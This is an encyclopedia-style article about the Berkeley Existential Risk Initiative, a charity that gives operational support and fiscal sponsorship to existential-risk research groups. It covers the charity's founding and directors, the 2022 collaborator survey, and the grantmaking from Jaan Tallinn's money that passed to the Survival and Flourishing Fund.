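# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI)

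## Why BERI was founded and who has run it

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a small American charity that does administrative work for researchers who study how to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. In a 2026 job notice, BERI describes itself as a fully remote organisation that gives university research groups and other projects "operational support and fiscal sponsorship". This means it hires people, pays bills and buys equipment for the groups, and looks after money for projects that have no charity of their own. In 2026 its executive director, who posts as elizabethcooper on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can), summarised *Coming Up for Air*, BERI's first blog post in nearly two years. She wrote that BERI had more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and had exceeded $8.26 million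 in grants in 2025. BERI uses "collaboration" to mean a continuing arrangement to support a particular research group or academic.

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second kind includes disasters that leave survivors, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, also counts events that kill a large part of the population and leave the rest unable to rebuild present living standards. People in the field worry most about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI that humans cannot control. BERI at first worked only on AI, because its leaders had experience in that area, and now also works in biosecurity.

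A public charity is a US nonprofit that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code and may receive tax-deductible gifts from many donors. Because BERI is a public charity, a foundation that wants to help a professor's group can give money to BERI about as easily as to the university. BERI can spend the money on the group's behalf without it entering the university's accounts.

### Why a research group can have money and be unable to spend it

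When a donor funds a research group, the money normally goes to the university, which is the group's legal employer and buyer. The professor who leads the group decides what it needs but has to get it through the university's procedures. If the group wants a web developer for a few hours a week, the university may have to approve a new contractor or create a post, and the paperwork for ten hours of work can be much the same as for a thousand. Purchases have to come from approved suppliers and fall within permitted categories of expense. The administrators keep office hours and often serve a whole department. A large institution has good reasons for these controls, but they work badly for small, irregular and urgent needs.

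BERI's early funders shared this diagnosis. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, wrote of its "impression" that academic institutions often find it hard to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that pools donations for work on the long-run future, expected BERI to be able to help several organisations and move faster than a university because it was independent of any university. When Open Philanthropy later recommended $70,000 to enlarge BERI's 2024 intake of collaborators, it described BERI's services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". These experienced grantmakers agree with one another, but their judgements are still impressions. A comparison of how many weeks a university and BERI each take to engage the same contractor would be better evidence.

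### The founding case

BERI's founder, Andrew Critch, is an AI safety researcher. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013, traded stocks in New York, and from 2015 to 2017 was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. In 2017 he moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. BERI was incorporated in February of that year.

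Critch first asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000. The fund granted $14,838.02, all the money it had, on March 21, according to its payout report *March 2017* (2017). Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reports that the fund's manager got the rest from a donors' group called the EA Giving Group and from a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends gifts to charities.

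BERI made its full case a little later, in a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy. BERI (2017) proposed to hire contractors and part-time employees to do sporadic tasks for x-risk researchers. Researchers would tell BERI what they needed done, and the executive director, with advice from others, would judge each task on its likely impact and its "replaceability", meaning whether somebody else would do the work anyway.

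Much of the case for BERI rested on its small size. A small nonprofit has few people to consult, so it can decide quickly whether to fund something or take on a job. For a workshop or a deadline, that speed may determine whether help arrives at all. A small nonprofit can also try people out easily, which BERI named as one of its strengths relative to groups inside universities. Its policy was to give a new contractor or employee a small project, typically for two months, before offering anything that needed serious training or supervision. BERI expected to try a few people per role before finding a good one, and it budgeted for several trial periods per role.

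BERI also had few restrictions on what it could fund. The proposal's examples include office snacks, ergonomic desks, travel bookings, grants for visiting researchers, and money for courses and conferences that would improve researchers' mathematics or programming. BERI aimed to offer "essentially any amenity that a company could provide to its staff". A university could in principle pay for many of these things, but someone would have to find the right budget line for each.

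Part of the argument concerns incentives rather than bureaucracy. CHAI needed engineering work, such as releasing its software as open source and reproducing other groups' results in a form it could use. Young academics have little reason to do this work because their careers depend on written research, while programmers who want industry jobs have good reason to do it because companies value finished products. A university that relied on doctoral students might therefore leave the work undone even if its administration were perfect, whereas BERI could hire people suited to it. BERI also hoped that researchers with this kind of help would feel that someone believed in what they were doing.

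These advantages are limited because BERI must still follow the law, even though it is free of a university's internal rules. The proposal did not dwell on this limit. In its 2026 notice for a deputy director, BERI lists subjects to learn on the job, including the rules on who counts as a contractor, especially California's AB 5 (a 2019 law that made it harder to treat workers as independent contractors), tax compliance, and payments across borders. A university would have to do this work too, so BERI's claimed advantage is that it does the work faster and for clients it knows well.

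### The first jobs, the budget and the grant

By the time of the proposal, BERI had done two small jobs for CHAI. CHAI had arranged its first workshop at short notice and needed set-up outside business hours, when Berkeley's own staff were not available. BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston, who could work those hours. Gianna Kone, an administrator who worked for Russell at Berkeley, called this "extremely helpful" and wrote that a lasting arrangement with BERI could meet CHAI's needs outside the department's working hours.

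The other job was CHAI's website, which Smitha Milli, an incoming computer science doctoral student at Berkeley, had built and was maintaining herself. BERI lent CHAI a professional web developer while CHAI worked on hiring its own contractor through the university. Milli reported that the developer needed almost no oversight and usually finished requests the same day, faster than she had, which left her more attention for AI safety.

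Both accounts come from satisfied clients and appeared in a funding application, so they don't show how BERI performs in general. They are still useful because each describes a specific obstacle. Kone, who worked for the university and had no obvious reason to criticize its administration, confirmed that its staff could not have covered the workshop. In Milli's account, a future researcher was spending time on web maintenance, and BERI took over the work while the university was still hiring. A third testimonial, from Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, is much weaker evidence because he only hoped that Oxford might benefit later.

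To do more of this, BERI asked for enough money to cover a year and a half:

| Purpose | Cost over 18 months |
| --- | --- |
| Core operations | $162,490 |
| Contractors for CHAI | $241,400 |
| Total requested | $403,890 |
| Further contract work, if more money came | $245,810 |

About 40 per cent of the request was for running BERI itself: a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a contract writer. The CHAI money was for contractors. In rough order of priority, these were a machine learning engineer, a generalist for special projects, an event coordinator, a typesetter for scientific papers, a Python programmer and an illustrator. Part of the engineering work was to go into software for an AI virtual assistant, which CHAI planned to use to study how to align AI systems with human values. BERI wanted freedom to move money between roles as needs changed. It said it was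 applying before it had a robust track record because an organisation that runs on people's labour struggles to recruit them unless it can promise at least a year of work, and BERI had only about $50,000 available, including pledges and a $5,000 loan.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890, which covered the main request in full but not the optional extra. Timelines Wiki dates the grant to July 2017. Open Philanthropy saw BERI as valuable insofar as it could provide these services to CHAI, and thought it "plausible" that other academic institutions would eventually benefit.

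BERI said it could not predict the trial's results, since part of its purpose was to react to needs as they arose. It expected its collaborators to end up "satisfied and supported", and it called this a useful proxy for success to the extent that it trusted its choice of collaborators. That condition matters because a researcher's satisfaction is decent evidence that the help was prompt and competent, but not that the research lowers the risk of catastrophe. BERI relied on its own judgement about that when choosing whom to help. Satisfaction is also a lenient measure of a free service. BERI planned to collect more objective measures as well, such as the hours of researchers' time saved and the hours contractors worked, and to record why it accepted or declined each request. It meant to share all this with funders in confidence and keep it off its website, so outsiders could not have checked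 the results.

### From Critch to Bernath to Cooper

Critch ran BERI as a volunteer. According to the proposal, he wanted to spend at most one day a week on it because he was also a full-time researcher, and the deputy director BERI hoped to hire might one day replace him. BERI's tax returns for 2018 and 2019 list him as executive director and board chair, unpaid, at about eight hours a week, according to *Andrew Critch* on Siviq, a website that republishes the returns of US nonprofits.

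Critch also worked full-time at CHAI from 2017 to 2021, so he was vetting requests for BERI's help while belonging to the group that made most of them. He saw firsthand what researchers lacked, but he also had a reason to find CHAI's requests worthwhile.

Sawyer Bernath took over next, in 2019 or 2020 depending on the source. A biography on the website of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, *Sawyer Bernath*, gives 2019 to 2024 as Bernath's years as executive director. The EA Forum wiki entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Bernath last edited in July 2022, says Bernath had run BERI since 2020 and cites Critch's February 2020 announcement, *Board and Staff Changes*. 2020 is the better date for the handover, because BERI's tax return for 2019 still named Critch as executive director, although Bernath joined the staff that year. There is no sign of another director between the two.

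Bernath had a physics degree and had managed production at an optics company and a robotics company. With the change of director, the job also went from one day a week of volunteer work to a full-time paid position. Critch's hours fell to three a week in 2020 and one a week from 2021.

Elizabeth Cooper, the current executive director, was Bernath's deputy. While deputy, she was also a visiting researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge from March 2024 to February 2025. According to CSER's page *Elizabeth Cooper*, she worked there on fundraising, field-building, and a taxonomy of projects that might help humanity survive and flourish.

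Cooper became director around the end of 2024. On October 17, she published a recruitment post about her experience as deputy director, which suggests that BERI was already preparing to fill her place. The 2023 tax return in Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* shows Bernath still signing as executive director on November 11. The 2024 return, also in Siviq, lists both as executive director and Cooper as principal officer. Together with Bernath's own end date of 2024, this suggests a handover in the last weeks of the year, though the exact day and terms are uncertain. Bernath is now operations director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In 2026, Cooper was looking for a deputy who could eventually succeed her.

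Critch has remained involved with BERI, whose 2024 tax return lists him as unpaid board chair and president, working one hour a week. His website calls him founder and president and gives his commitment as about an hour a month in one place and about an hour a week in another. Either figure is too little time to manage the organisation from day to day. Since spring 2022 he has worked full-time as chief executive of Encultured AI, which now trades as HealthcareAgents, and he still spends about a day a week as a research scientist at CHAI.

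## How BERI supports university research groups

Most groups now reach BERI through an open call for applications, which BERI posts on the EA Forum. In 2022, BERI sought applications from people working on "longtermist projects", meaning projects that aim mainly to improve the far future. In 2023, it invited "university-affiliated research groups and individual academics" to apply by the end of August if their research fitted its mission. Applicants don't need to be part of a formal group, and BERI has taken on single professors.

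BERI's oldest collaborations began more informally. Its 2017 proposal described potential partners coming to BERI with gaps they already knew about and then discussing with BERI whether it could fill them. CHAI and FHI both approached BERI this way, before there were any application rounds.

### From application to purchase

BERI selects groups mainly by judging whether their research serves its own mission. On an older version of its homepage, stored by the web index netatlas, BERI promises to support collaborators "in whatever way they need" to pursue a mission that it has already vetted. In 2017 the executive director had intended to vet every task for its likely impact. That was feasible with one main client but would be very slow with twenty, and BERI had only one full-time member of core staff until 2023. BERI now seems to turn down few requests from groups it has accepted, so choosing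 a group poorly would be a serious mistake.

A group accepted through an open round starts as a trial collaborator, with an initial period of support that lets BERI see what the group asks for before committing to more. At the end of 2021 BERI had five main collaborations: CHAI, CSER, FHI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), and the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. SERI and the Amherst laboratory had both started as trials. Ten more trials were under way, most of them with AI researchers at universities such as Cambridge, Cornell, MIT and Princeton. Two of the ten were with the Sculpting Evolution group at the MIT Media Lab, which works in biology, and Yale Effective Altruism, a student organisation.

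Once BERI has accepted a group, a researcher who needs something writes to a contact at BERI, often by email or Slack message. BERI must then check that the expense serves its charitable purpose, because US law lets a 501(c)(3) charity spend money only on its tax-exempt purposes. Hiring a copy editor for an AI safety paper easily qualifies. BERI must also check that it can legally pay the person or supplier, which takes more care when the payment crosses a border.

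If BERI approves a request, it places the order, pays the bill or signs the contract itself. Sawyer Bernath, BERI's director at the time, gives some typical cases in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (2022), posted under the Forum name sawyer. BERI had hired software engineers, graphic designers, web developers and copy editors. It had also paid for monthly software subscriptions and contractors in other countries, and bought goods from suppliers that a university didn't support. In one example, a group needed a research assistant for a month, at two days' notice. BERI also keeps an Uber account that collaborators can use for travel, so they don't have to pay for a taxi and claim the money back.

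Researchers in other fields face the same obstacles. In the same post, Bernath asked whether people studying global poverty or animal welfare would benefit equally from such support, and thought it unlikely that existential risk researchers met more bureaucracy than others. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, replied that the difference might be where people work. His rough impression was that effective altruists concerned with the long-term future are much more often at universities. If so, BERI has many clients in this field because the field is unusually academic.

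### What is free and what needs its own money

BERI doesn't charge its collaborators. According to its calls for applications, the support a successful applicant can get includes equipment, software, food, travel and the hiring of experts. A group can therefore ask for help with a small job without first writing a grant proposal, which might take longer than the job.

Large or lasting expenses usually require money raised specifically for them, which BERI receives as a gift and uses to make the purchases or payments. In May 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended a $210,000 grant to BERI for student stipends in SERI's summer research fellowship at Stanford. Because BERI was the recipient, the stipends didn't have to go through Stanford's payroll. If a grant that pays for a group's assistant runs out, the group loses the assistant, whereas a group that loses BERI's free help with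 errands can still do them itself, though more slowly.

Staff are the most complicated thing BERI provides, because their employer and day-to-day supervisor are in different organisations. When BERI advertised for a deputy director in July 2022, Bernath said that everyone it had hired in the previous three years was "embedded at some particular research group" and had no part in running BERI. The research group decides what these staff work on, while BERI handles their contracts, pay and the legal obligations of an employer. BERI also has a code of conduct for all its employees and contractors, and people can report harassment by any of them to its executive director or an outside mediator, according to the *Transparency* page on its website.

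This arrangement suits a professor who wants help without the work of being an employer. It is awkward for BERI, which is legally responsible for people whose work it rarely sees. If a professor and an assistant have a dispute, BERI may have to resolve it from another city or country.

### CHAI, CSER and FHI

CHAI has used BERI for the widest range of work. In 2017 BERI coordinated events and did web development for CHAI, and proposed hiring machine learning researchers. It later hired them, and in November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 over two years for the collaboration, including a year of support for those researchers.

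Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists a later, larger grant of $1,126,160 for BERI to set up a computing cluster for CHAI's own use, buy computing resources, and hire a part-time system administrator. A cluster is a set of linked machines on which researchers train and test AI models. Speed matters here too, because a delay of a few weeks in buying hardware can hold up a whole group's experiments. But BERI was now also looking after expensive equipment that needed a specialist to keep it working.

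The best-known link between CSER and BERI is that Elizabeth Cooper was a visiting researcher at CSER while she was BERI's deputy director. BERI's core staff normally work on contracts and payments from a distance, so it was unusual for one of its two full-time staff to contribute to a collaborator's plans. The visit also gave Cooper a close view of what a university centre needs, shortly before she took charge of BERI. It isn't clear how much of her time at CSER counted as work for BERI, so the visit is better evidence of a close relationship than of what BERI usually did for the centre.

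BERI had a few small projects in development with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2017, and by the end of 2021 FHI was one of BERI's five main partners. Oxford's rules had by then become much more restrictive. In its account of its closure, FHI describes "administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which it was part of. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

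In one sense, BERI is ideally placed to help during a hiring freeze, since an independent charity can hire an assistant or an editor without the faculty's permission. But BERI could do nothing about the contracts of FHI's researchers, who were Oxford employees, and it had no say over whether the institute survived. Outside support can make up for a slow administration but gives little protection against a hostile one, because the university still controls the group's posts, offices and name.

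The closure ended the collaboration between FHI and BERI. FHI's former researchers didn't automatically keep BERI's help, because BERI supports groups and academics it has accepted, and a person who leaves a supported group may no longer qualify. One respondent to BERI's 2022 survey had to move operations elsewhere after leaving an organisation that BERI supported, and wrote that it "would have been really useful" to stay with BERI for longer.

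### Cybersecurity and robotics

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research centre at Berkeley, was one of BERI's trial collaborators in 2021. It worked with BERI on standards for managing the risks of AI. Such a standard sets out how a company should identify what could go wrong with a system, estimate how bad it would be, and reduce the danger before and after release. Companies can adopt the standard voluntarily, and regulators can later refer to it in their rules. Developing one requires people to draft guidance, collect comments from industry and revise the text many times. Universities reward this work less than research papers, which makes it similar to the engineering that BERI offered to do for CHAI.

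BERI also supported Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory, which Jaime Fernández Fisac leads, on a trial basis in 2021, and was still supporting it in 2026. That April, BERI advertised for a part-time executive research assistant to help the laboratory with research operations, publications and outreach. The job was remote and paid $35 to $50 an hour, starting at ten hours a week. According to the notice, BERI would employ the assistant, and the laboratory was looking for someone with a background in robotics or AI who could work independently and found research on safety-critical systems compelling.

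The first term was six months, with a "strong expectation" of an extension if fundraising succeeded. At those rates the assistant would earn about $9,000 to $13,000 in the first term, far less than the cost of a computing cluster. A post this small and specialised is awkward for a university to fill. BERI can fill it quickly, but can't promise a second term until someone has raised the money.

### How many groups BERI supports

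BERI has grown a great deal since 2022, though its published figures exaggerate how precisely anyone can measure the growth:

| Date | BERI's figure | What BERI said it was counting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2022 | 14 | University collaborations |
| July 2022 | 22 | Research groups |
| January 2024 | 37 | University groups |
| April 2026 | More than 115 | Active collaborations in 15 countries |

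The first three figures seem comparable. BERI (2024) explained part of the rise by reporting that it took on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any previous year. Its full-time core staff also doubled that year, from one person to two, but that left an average of more than 18 groups per person.

The figure for 2026 is harder to interpret. The April job notice, like BERI's blog post, refers to "active collaborations". According to BERI's homepage from the same month, it *has supported* over 115 research groups and projects, which would normally mean all those it had ever helped. But the homepage also gives a total of more than 150, and an alternative version of the text on the same page gives 105 instead of 115.

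BERI may have had about 115 active collaborations, out of 150 since 2017, and worded one sentence on its homepage loosely. Alternatively, 115 may have been a running total that somebody later described as active. The total of 150 makes the first explanation more likely, but not certain.

The 115 collaborations on BERI's homepage include fellowship programmes, policy initiatives and projects under its fiscal sponsorship, while the older figure of 37 covers only university groups. The university programme therefore hasn't necessarily tripled, and may have grown much less.

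BERI's figures for its spending on university groups are more consistent, at least up to 2023. BERI reported a total since 2017 of over $1 million in a call for collaborators during the COVID-19 pandemic, over $2 million in a later call, over $4 million in the 2022 call and over $6 million in the 2023 call. It therefore provided about as much support in the year before the 2023 call as in its first several years combined. The 2026 homepage gives a much higher total of over $33 million, but that covers all of BERI's programme spending since 2017, not only its support for university groups.

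### The 2022 survey

The growth in groups and spending shows that researchers want BERI's help, but not whether that help changes what they achieve. The most direct evidence on that question comes from an anonymous survey that BERI ran in January 2022. BERI wrote to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations. It favoured those it had helped recently, and added some who had worked with it especially closely before 2021. Of the 58, 28 replied.

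BERI asked respondents to estimate what would have happened to the projects it helped with if it had not helped. On average, they thought that 35 per cent would probably not have happened, and that another 54 per cent would still have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time and effort. This leaves about 11 per cent for which BERI's help made little difference.

BERI also asked how often its involvement had made things slower or more difficult. Only 23 people answered. Of these, 22 said never, and one said it had happened with 20 per cent of projects, which gives an average of about 1 per cent.

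The written comments were mostly about speed and ease. One respondent valued "simple, straightforward help with processes that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Another doubted they could have set up an organisation without BERI. Several praised their contact at BERI. There were few complaints. One came from the person who lost support after changing jobs, and another from a respondent who found BERI's advice "generally 90% good but sometimes not" and wished they had sometimes followed their own intuition instead.

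These results are encouraging, and they usefully distinguish projects that BERI made possible from those it only made easier. But the percentages are rough guesses by people who were receiving a free service. Anonymity made it easier for them to criticise BERI, though they still had an interest in the service continuing. It is also hard for them to know what they would have done without help. A researcher who says a project would never have happened may be forgetting that university administrators or a determined student might eventually have managed it.

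The choice of recipients probably raised the figures. People BERI had helped recently were likely to remember the details better, but they were also likely to be its more active and satisfied users. Somebody who had tried BERI once and given up was less likely to get the survey. The result also depends heavily on the 30 people who didn't reply. If we make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that BERI made none of their projects possible, the average across all 58 falls from 35 per cent to about 17.

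Another weakness, which BERI itself pointed out, is that its averages give every respondent equal weight, regardless of how many projects they had with BERI. A professor who had asked for help once counts as much as a centre manager who had asked thirty times. The averages also ignore the size of the projects, so a one-day event can count as much as a year of software development. A project that would only have been slower without BERI might have lost an afternoon or missed a conference deadline by months.

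The survey's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Nobody has compared the groups BERI supports with similar groups it doesn't. BERI could make a fair comparison using its application rounds, since each presumably has some applicants who narrowly get in and some who narrowly miss. A year later, BERI could ask both sets how many projects they had finished and how many hours they had spent on administration. The study would be small, and the stronger applicants might do better anyway, but it wouldn't rely on people imagining what would have happened without BERI. Published papers are a poor substitute because BERI doesn't require credit and the acknowledgements often omit it.

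It is unclear whether BERI has repeated the survey. Its 2023 call directed applicants to "recent collaborator survey results", which could mean the January 2022 survey or a newer one. BERI's page of public documents, updated in July 2025, lists annual reports for 2020 to 2023 but no survey. At the time of the 2022 survey, BERI had 14 university collaborations and one full-time core staff member, and its collaborators' experience may have changed since then.

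## BERI's grants from Jaan Tallinn's money and the start of the Survival and Flourishing Fund

From 2017 to 2019, BERI also made grants, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and became a major funder of work on existential risk.

If a donor like Tallinn funds research groups directly, somebody has to find the groups, read their plans, draw up agreements, make the payments and check later how the money was used. A donor who doesn't want to hire people for this can give one large sum to a charity and let it make the grants. The donor can also finish giving before the end of a tax year, while the charity takes months to decide who should receive the money.

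The drawback is that the donor loses control of the money, which now belongs to the charity. The donor may give advice, but the charity's board makes the final decision. The donor therefore depends on the judgement of the people who run the charity, including their judgement of their own friends and former colleagues.

### The gift and the first grants

BERI announced its grants programme in September 2017. Three months later, Tallinn gave the programme about $5 million, according to Timelines Wiki. His gift was about twelve times as large as the grant Open Philanthropy had recommended that July. BERI's 2017 tax return on Siviq shows revenue of $8.28 million, expenses of $0.67 million, and $7.61 million left at the end of the year.

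Tallinn had probably also given money earlier in 2017. BERI was making grants before December, and the December gift and the other donations on record from that year total roughly $5.7 million, which leaves about $2.6 million of BERI's revenue unexplained.

Timelines Wiki lists these grants to organisations up to the spring of 2018:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose or occasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
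| September 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $100,000 | Launch of the grants programme |
| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | Launch of the grants programme |
| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $50,000 | Second grant |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | MIRI's year-end fundraiser |
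| December 2017 | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $100,000 | First grant |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of LessWrong 2.0 |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |

CFAR is a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. In late 2017, CFAR told its alumni that its plans for the coming year depended heavily on its fundraiser and on how quickly, and at what cost, it could secure a permanent venue. BERI's $800,000 met a need that CFAR had already made public. LessWrong 2.0 was a rebuilt version of a discussion site about rationality and AI.

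A workshop venue would reduce the risk of human extinction only indirectly. The grant makes sense if the workshops lead capable people to work on existential risk, or help those who already do to think more clearly. That is harder to check than whether a conference took place, and the grant was larger than all the others in the table combined.

### Who made the decisions

Critch had a central part in these grants as executive director and board chair. In January 2018 BERI set up a second charity, the BERI Support Fund. Timelines Wiki describes the fund as creating more oversight of grantmaking, and its author added the query "how?"

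According to the Support Fund's 2018 tax return, also on Siviq, the fund was a Type I supporting organisation, a charity that exists to help another charity and is controlled by it. BERI appointed most of the fund's directors. The founding documents allowed the fund to support only organisations that none of its donors controlled. This rule stops donors from steering tax-deductible money back to their own organisations, but it doesn't stop grantmakers from favouring organisations they know.

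Critch was also president of the Support Fund. The other two board members were McKenzie Ashkie, the treasurer, and Raymond Arnold, the secretary. Together, the three spent about an hour a week on the fund, and BERI's staff did most of the administration. The second board added some scrutiny, because two more people had to look at each grant, but it did not give the decision to people outside BERI's influence.

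The Support Fund handled only part of the money. Tallinn's December 2017 gift came before the fund existed and went to BERI itself. In 2018 the fund received property worth $1.53 million, sold it at a small loss, and began investigating possible grants without finishing any. It spent about $1.1 million in 2019, according to Siviq's summary of its later returns. In December 2021 it gave its last $16,680 to BERI and closed.

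Critch sought outside opinions in at least one difficult case. In December 2018 he posted *seeking information on three potential grantee organizations* on the EA Forum, asking for testimonials from people with direct experience of IPR, Leverage Research and Paradigm Academy. He also asked readers to pass a form on to others who might know something useful. The EA Forum's wiki describes Leverage as a nonprofit institute for research in "early stage science", and Paradigm as its sister organisation, which trains individuals and helps to start companies.

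A public appeal like this can reach people whom a grantmaker's own contacts would miss, such as former employees with complaints. It also reveals that a funder is unsure about three named organisations, which is uncomfortable for them whatever the answers are. Leverage later received some of Tallinn's money, after BERI's successor as his grantmaker recommended $80,000 for it in the first half of 2020.

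### Critch's ties to the grantees

Critch had worked for MIRI and, according to his biography on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) website, had co-founded CFAR. These were BERI's two largest early grantees, and together they received $1.2 million of the $1.375 million in the table, or 87 per cent.

That share may have fallen later, because the table stops in spring 2018 and BERI kept making grants. Intellispect, a website that summarises nonprofits' tax returns, lists 18 grants from BERI totalling $5.9 million between 2018 and 2022.

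In April 2018 BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative. Anna Salamon of CFAR, BERI's largest grantee, joined BERI as a volunteer to manage it.

The grants may still have been good ones. In 2017 few people worked on existential risk, and almost anyone who understood CFAR or MIRI well enough to judge them would have worked with them or had friends there. An outsider might have chosen worse. But a grantmaker who helped start an organisation is likely to see its merits more easily than its faults, and will find it harder to turn down.

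BERI's bylaws include a conflict-of-interest policy. The Support Fund's version, as quoted in its tax return, required directors, officers and key employees to sign an annual statement disclosing any "Financial Interests and family relationships" that might cause a conflict. Having co-founded a nonprofit is neither, so if Critch no longer had a financial interest in CFAR, he could have complied with the wording of this rule without mentioning CFAR.

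Critch had thought about the ethics of his position, but more as a matter of character than of procedure. In 2017 he wrote two posts about "deserving trust" on his personal blog, and he referred to them in an October post on BERI's blog about how the organisation should grow. He wanted to know for himself that BERI was acting in a way "deserving of the implicit trust" of the societies and institutions that had empowered it. This is a demanding standard if taken seriously, but only Critch could tell whether he met it. A published record of who voted on each grant and who stepped aside would have let donors and rejected applicants judge for themselves. It isn't clear whether Critch stepped aside from the decisions about CFAR.

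### Project Grants for individuals

In 2018 BERI also invited individuals to apply for Project Grants by June 30. The grants were for people whose work served BERI's mission and who needed less supervision than an ordinary contractor. Possible projects included writing a book or research paper, making an educational video, organising a workshop, or starting a reading group for science students interested in existential risk.

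Applicants could live in any country but needed a working knowledge of English. BERI expected many of them to have jobs already, so it limited a grantee's total commitment to BERI and other employers to 50 hours a week. Anyone who planned to cut their hours at an existing job needed the employer's written agreement.

The maximum grant depended on how much time a person spent on the project. Someone working full time could receive up to $300,000 a year, of which no more than $150,000 could be salary. Someone working one day a week, or 20 per cent of full time, could receive up to $60,000 a year, with at most $30,000 as salary. Grantees could also ask BERI to keep part of the grant and pay the project's expenses directly, so that this part didn't count as their income.

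An anonymous committee of at least three people would rank the applications and fund them from the top down until the $750,000 budget ran out. Each member needed at least a year's experience in leadership, management or research at an institution concerned with humanity's long-term survival. At least 21 per cent of the committee had to come from outside BERI. On a committee of three or four, one outsider was enough, so BERI's own people could hold a majority.

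Grantees who didn't finish their projects had to report what had gone wrong and what they had learned. BERI could ask for the money back if it thought that they had not made a strong effort and that the lessons were of little value. One reader of the announcement objected that much of the benefit of such a grant is financial security, which people would lose if they feared having to repay the money after six or twelve months. BERI replied that it was very unlikely to ask for repayment, that it expected several projects to fail, and that nervous grantees could arrange regular check-ins or agree in advance on what would count as a strong effort.

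According to Grantable's *Project Grants Program*, an entry in a grants directory, BERI received 55 applications and made 18 grants worth $799,465, slightly more than it had budgeted. The grants ranged from $1,900 to $150,000. The listed areas include AI safety, AI policy, prediction platforms and "circling", a structured form of group conversation that some people in the field use to build trust.

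The committee's three members considered each applicant's past work, references and commitment to the long-term future. They also considered how much good the project might do for its cost, what harm it might cause, and what would happen if BERI didn't fund it. They consulted advisers, contacted referees, and spent a total of about 77 hours on the round. That is less than an hour and a half per application, which seems enough for a grant of $1,900 but not much for one of $150,000.

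The committee only made recommendations, which went to another BERI committee and then to the board, which Critch chaired. Anonymity protected the first committee's members from lobbying by applicants, many of whom they might well have known. It also prevented unsuccessful applicants from finding out whether any of the judges had ties to the winners.

### The handover in 2019

In August 2019 BERI announced that it would stop making grants to organisations from Tallinn's donations. It planned to hand this work to one or more teams or processes outside BERI, with Critch overseeing the transition. Critch would probably keep advising Tallinn independently, and BERI understood that Tallinn would keep funding existential risk reduction in other ways. BERI would still make grants to individuals in connection with its collaborations. It had not decided whether to ask Tallinn to fund another open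 competition like the one in 2018.

BERI's motives are less clear than its plan. One plausible motive is that grantmaking fitted badly with its main work of helping research groups free of charge. That work requires good relations with the groups, whereas a grantmaker has to compare them and disappoint most of them. Grantmaking would also have been fairly easy to give up, since so much of it depended on Critch, who could do it elsewhere.

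SFF succeeded BERI's organisational grants programme, which gave it about $2 million in 2019. That money had come from Tallinn. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large public charity, and recommended $1.8 million in grants from it in two rounds that autumn and winter.

CFAR was still a leading recipient, with $520,000 (about 29 per cent) of the $1.8 million, including the money for LessWrong. Its share of the BERI grants in the table above was 73 per cent. SFF also supported a wider range of causes, giving $320,000 to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, $160,000 to the Longevity Research Institute, and $30,000 to the Earth Law Center.

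The change made it harder for individuals to get funding, because SFF could at first give only to charities. A person who wanted a grant had to join a charity or find one to act as sponsor. In 2020, for example, SFF recommended $30,000 for one person's master's degree in mental health, and the payment went to Johns Hopkins University.

BERI took several more years to finish the grantmaking it had started. According to its 2022 tax return, it completed its last grants to individuals that year and passed on the leftover money, along with what remained of the Bay Area initiative's funds.

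### What changed under SFF

SFF uses the S-process, which Critch helped to develop. Several assessors evaluate the applications, so others also consider a group that one assessor dislikes or knows too well. Software helps to turn their judgements into a recommended sum for each applicant. The assessors change regularly, and SFF describes them as independent. Donors' priorities guide them, but they can recommend work outside those priorities.

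The same evaluations can also serve more than one donor. In the first half of 2020, LessWrong received $290,000 from SFF's own fund, $110,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly helps donors decide where to give, rather than collecting and spending their money.

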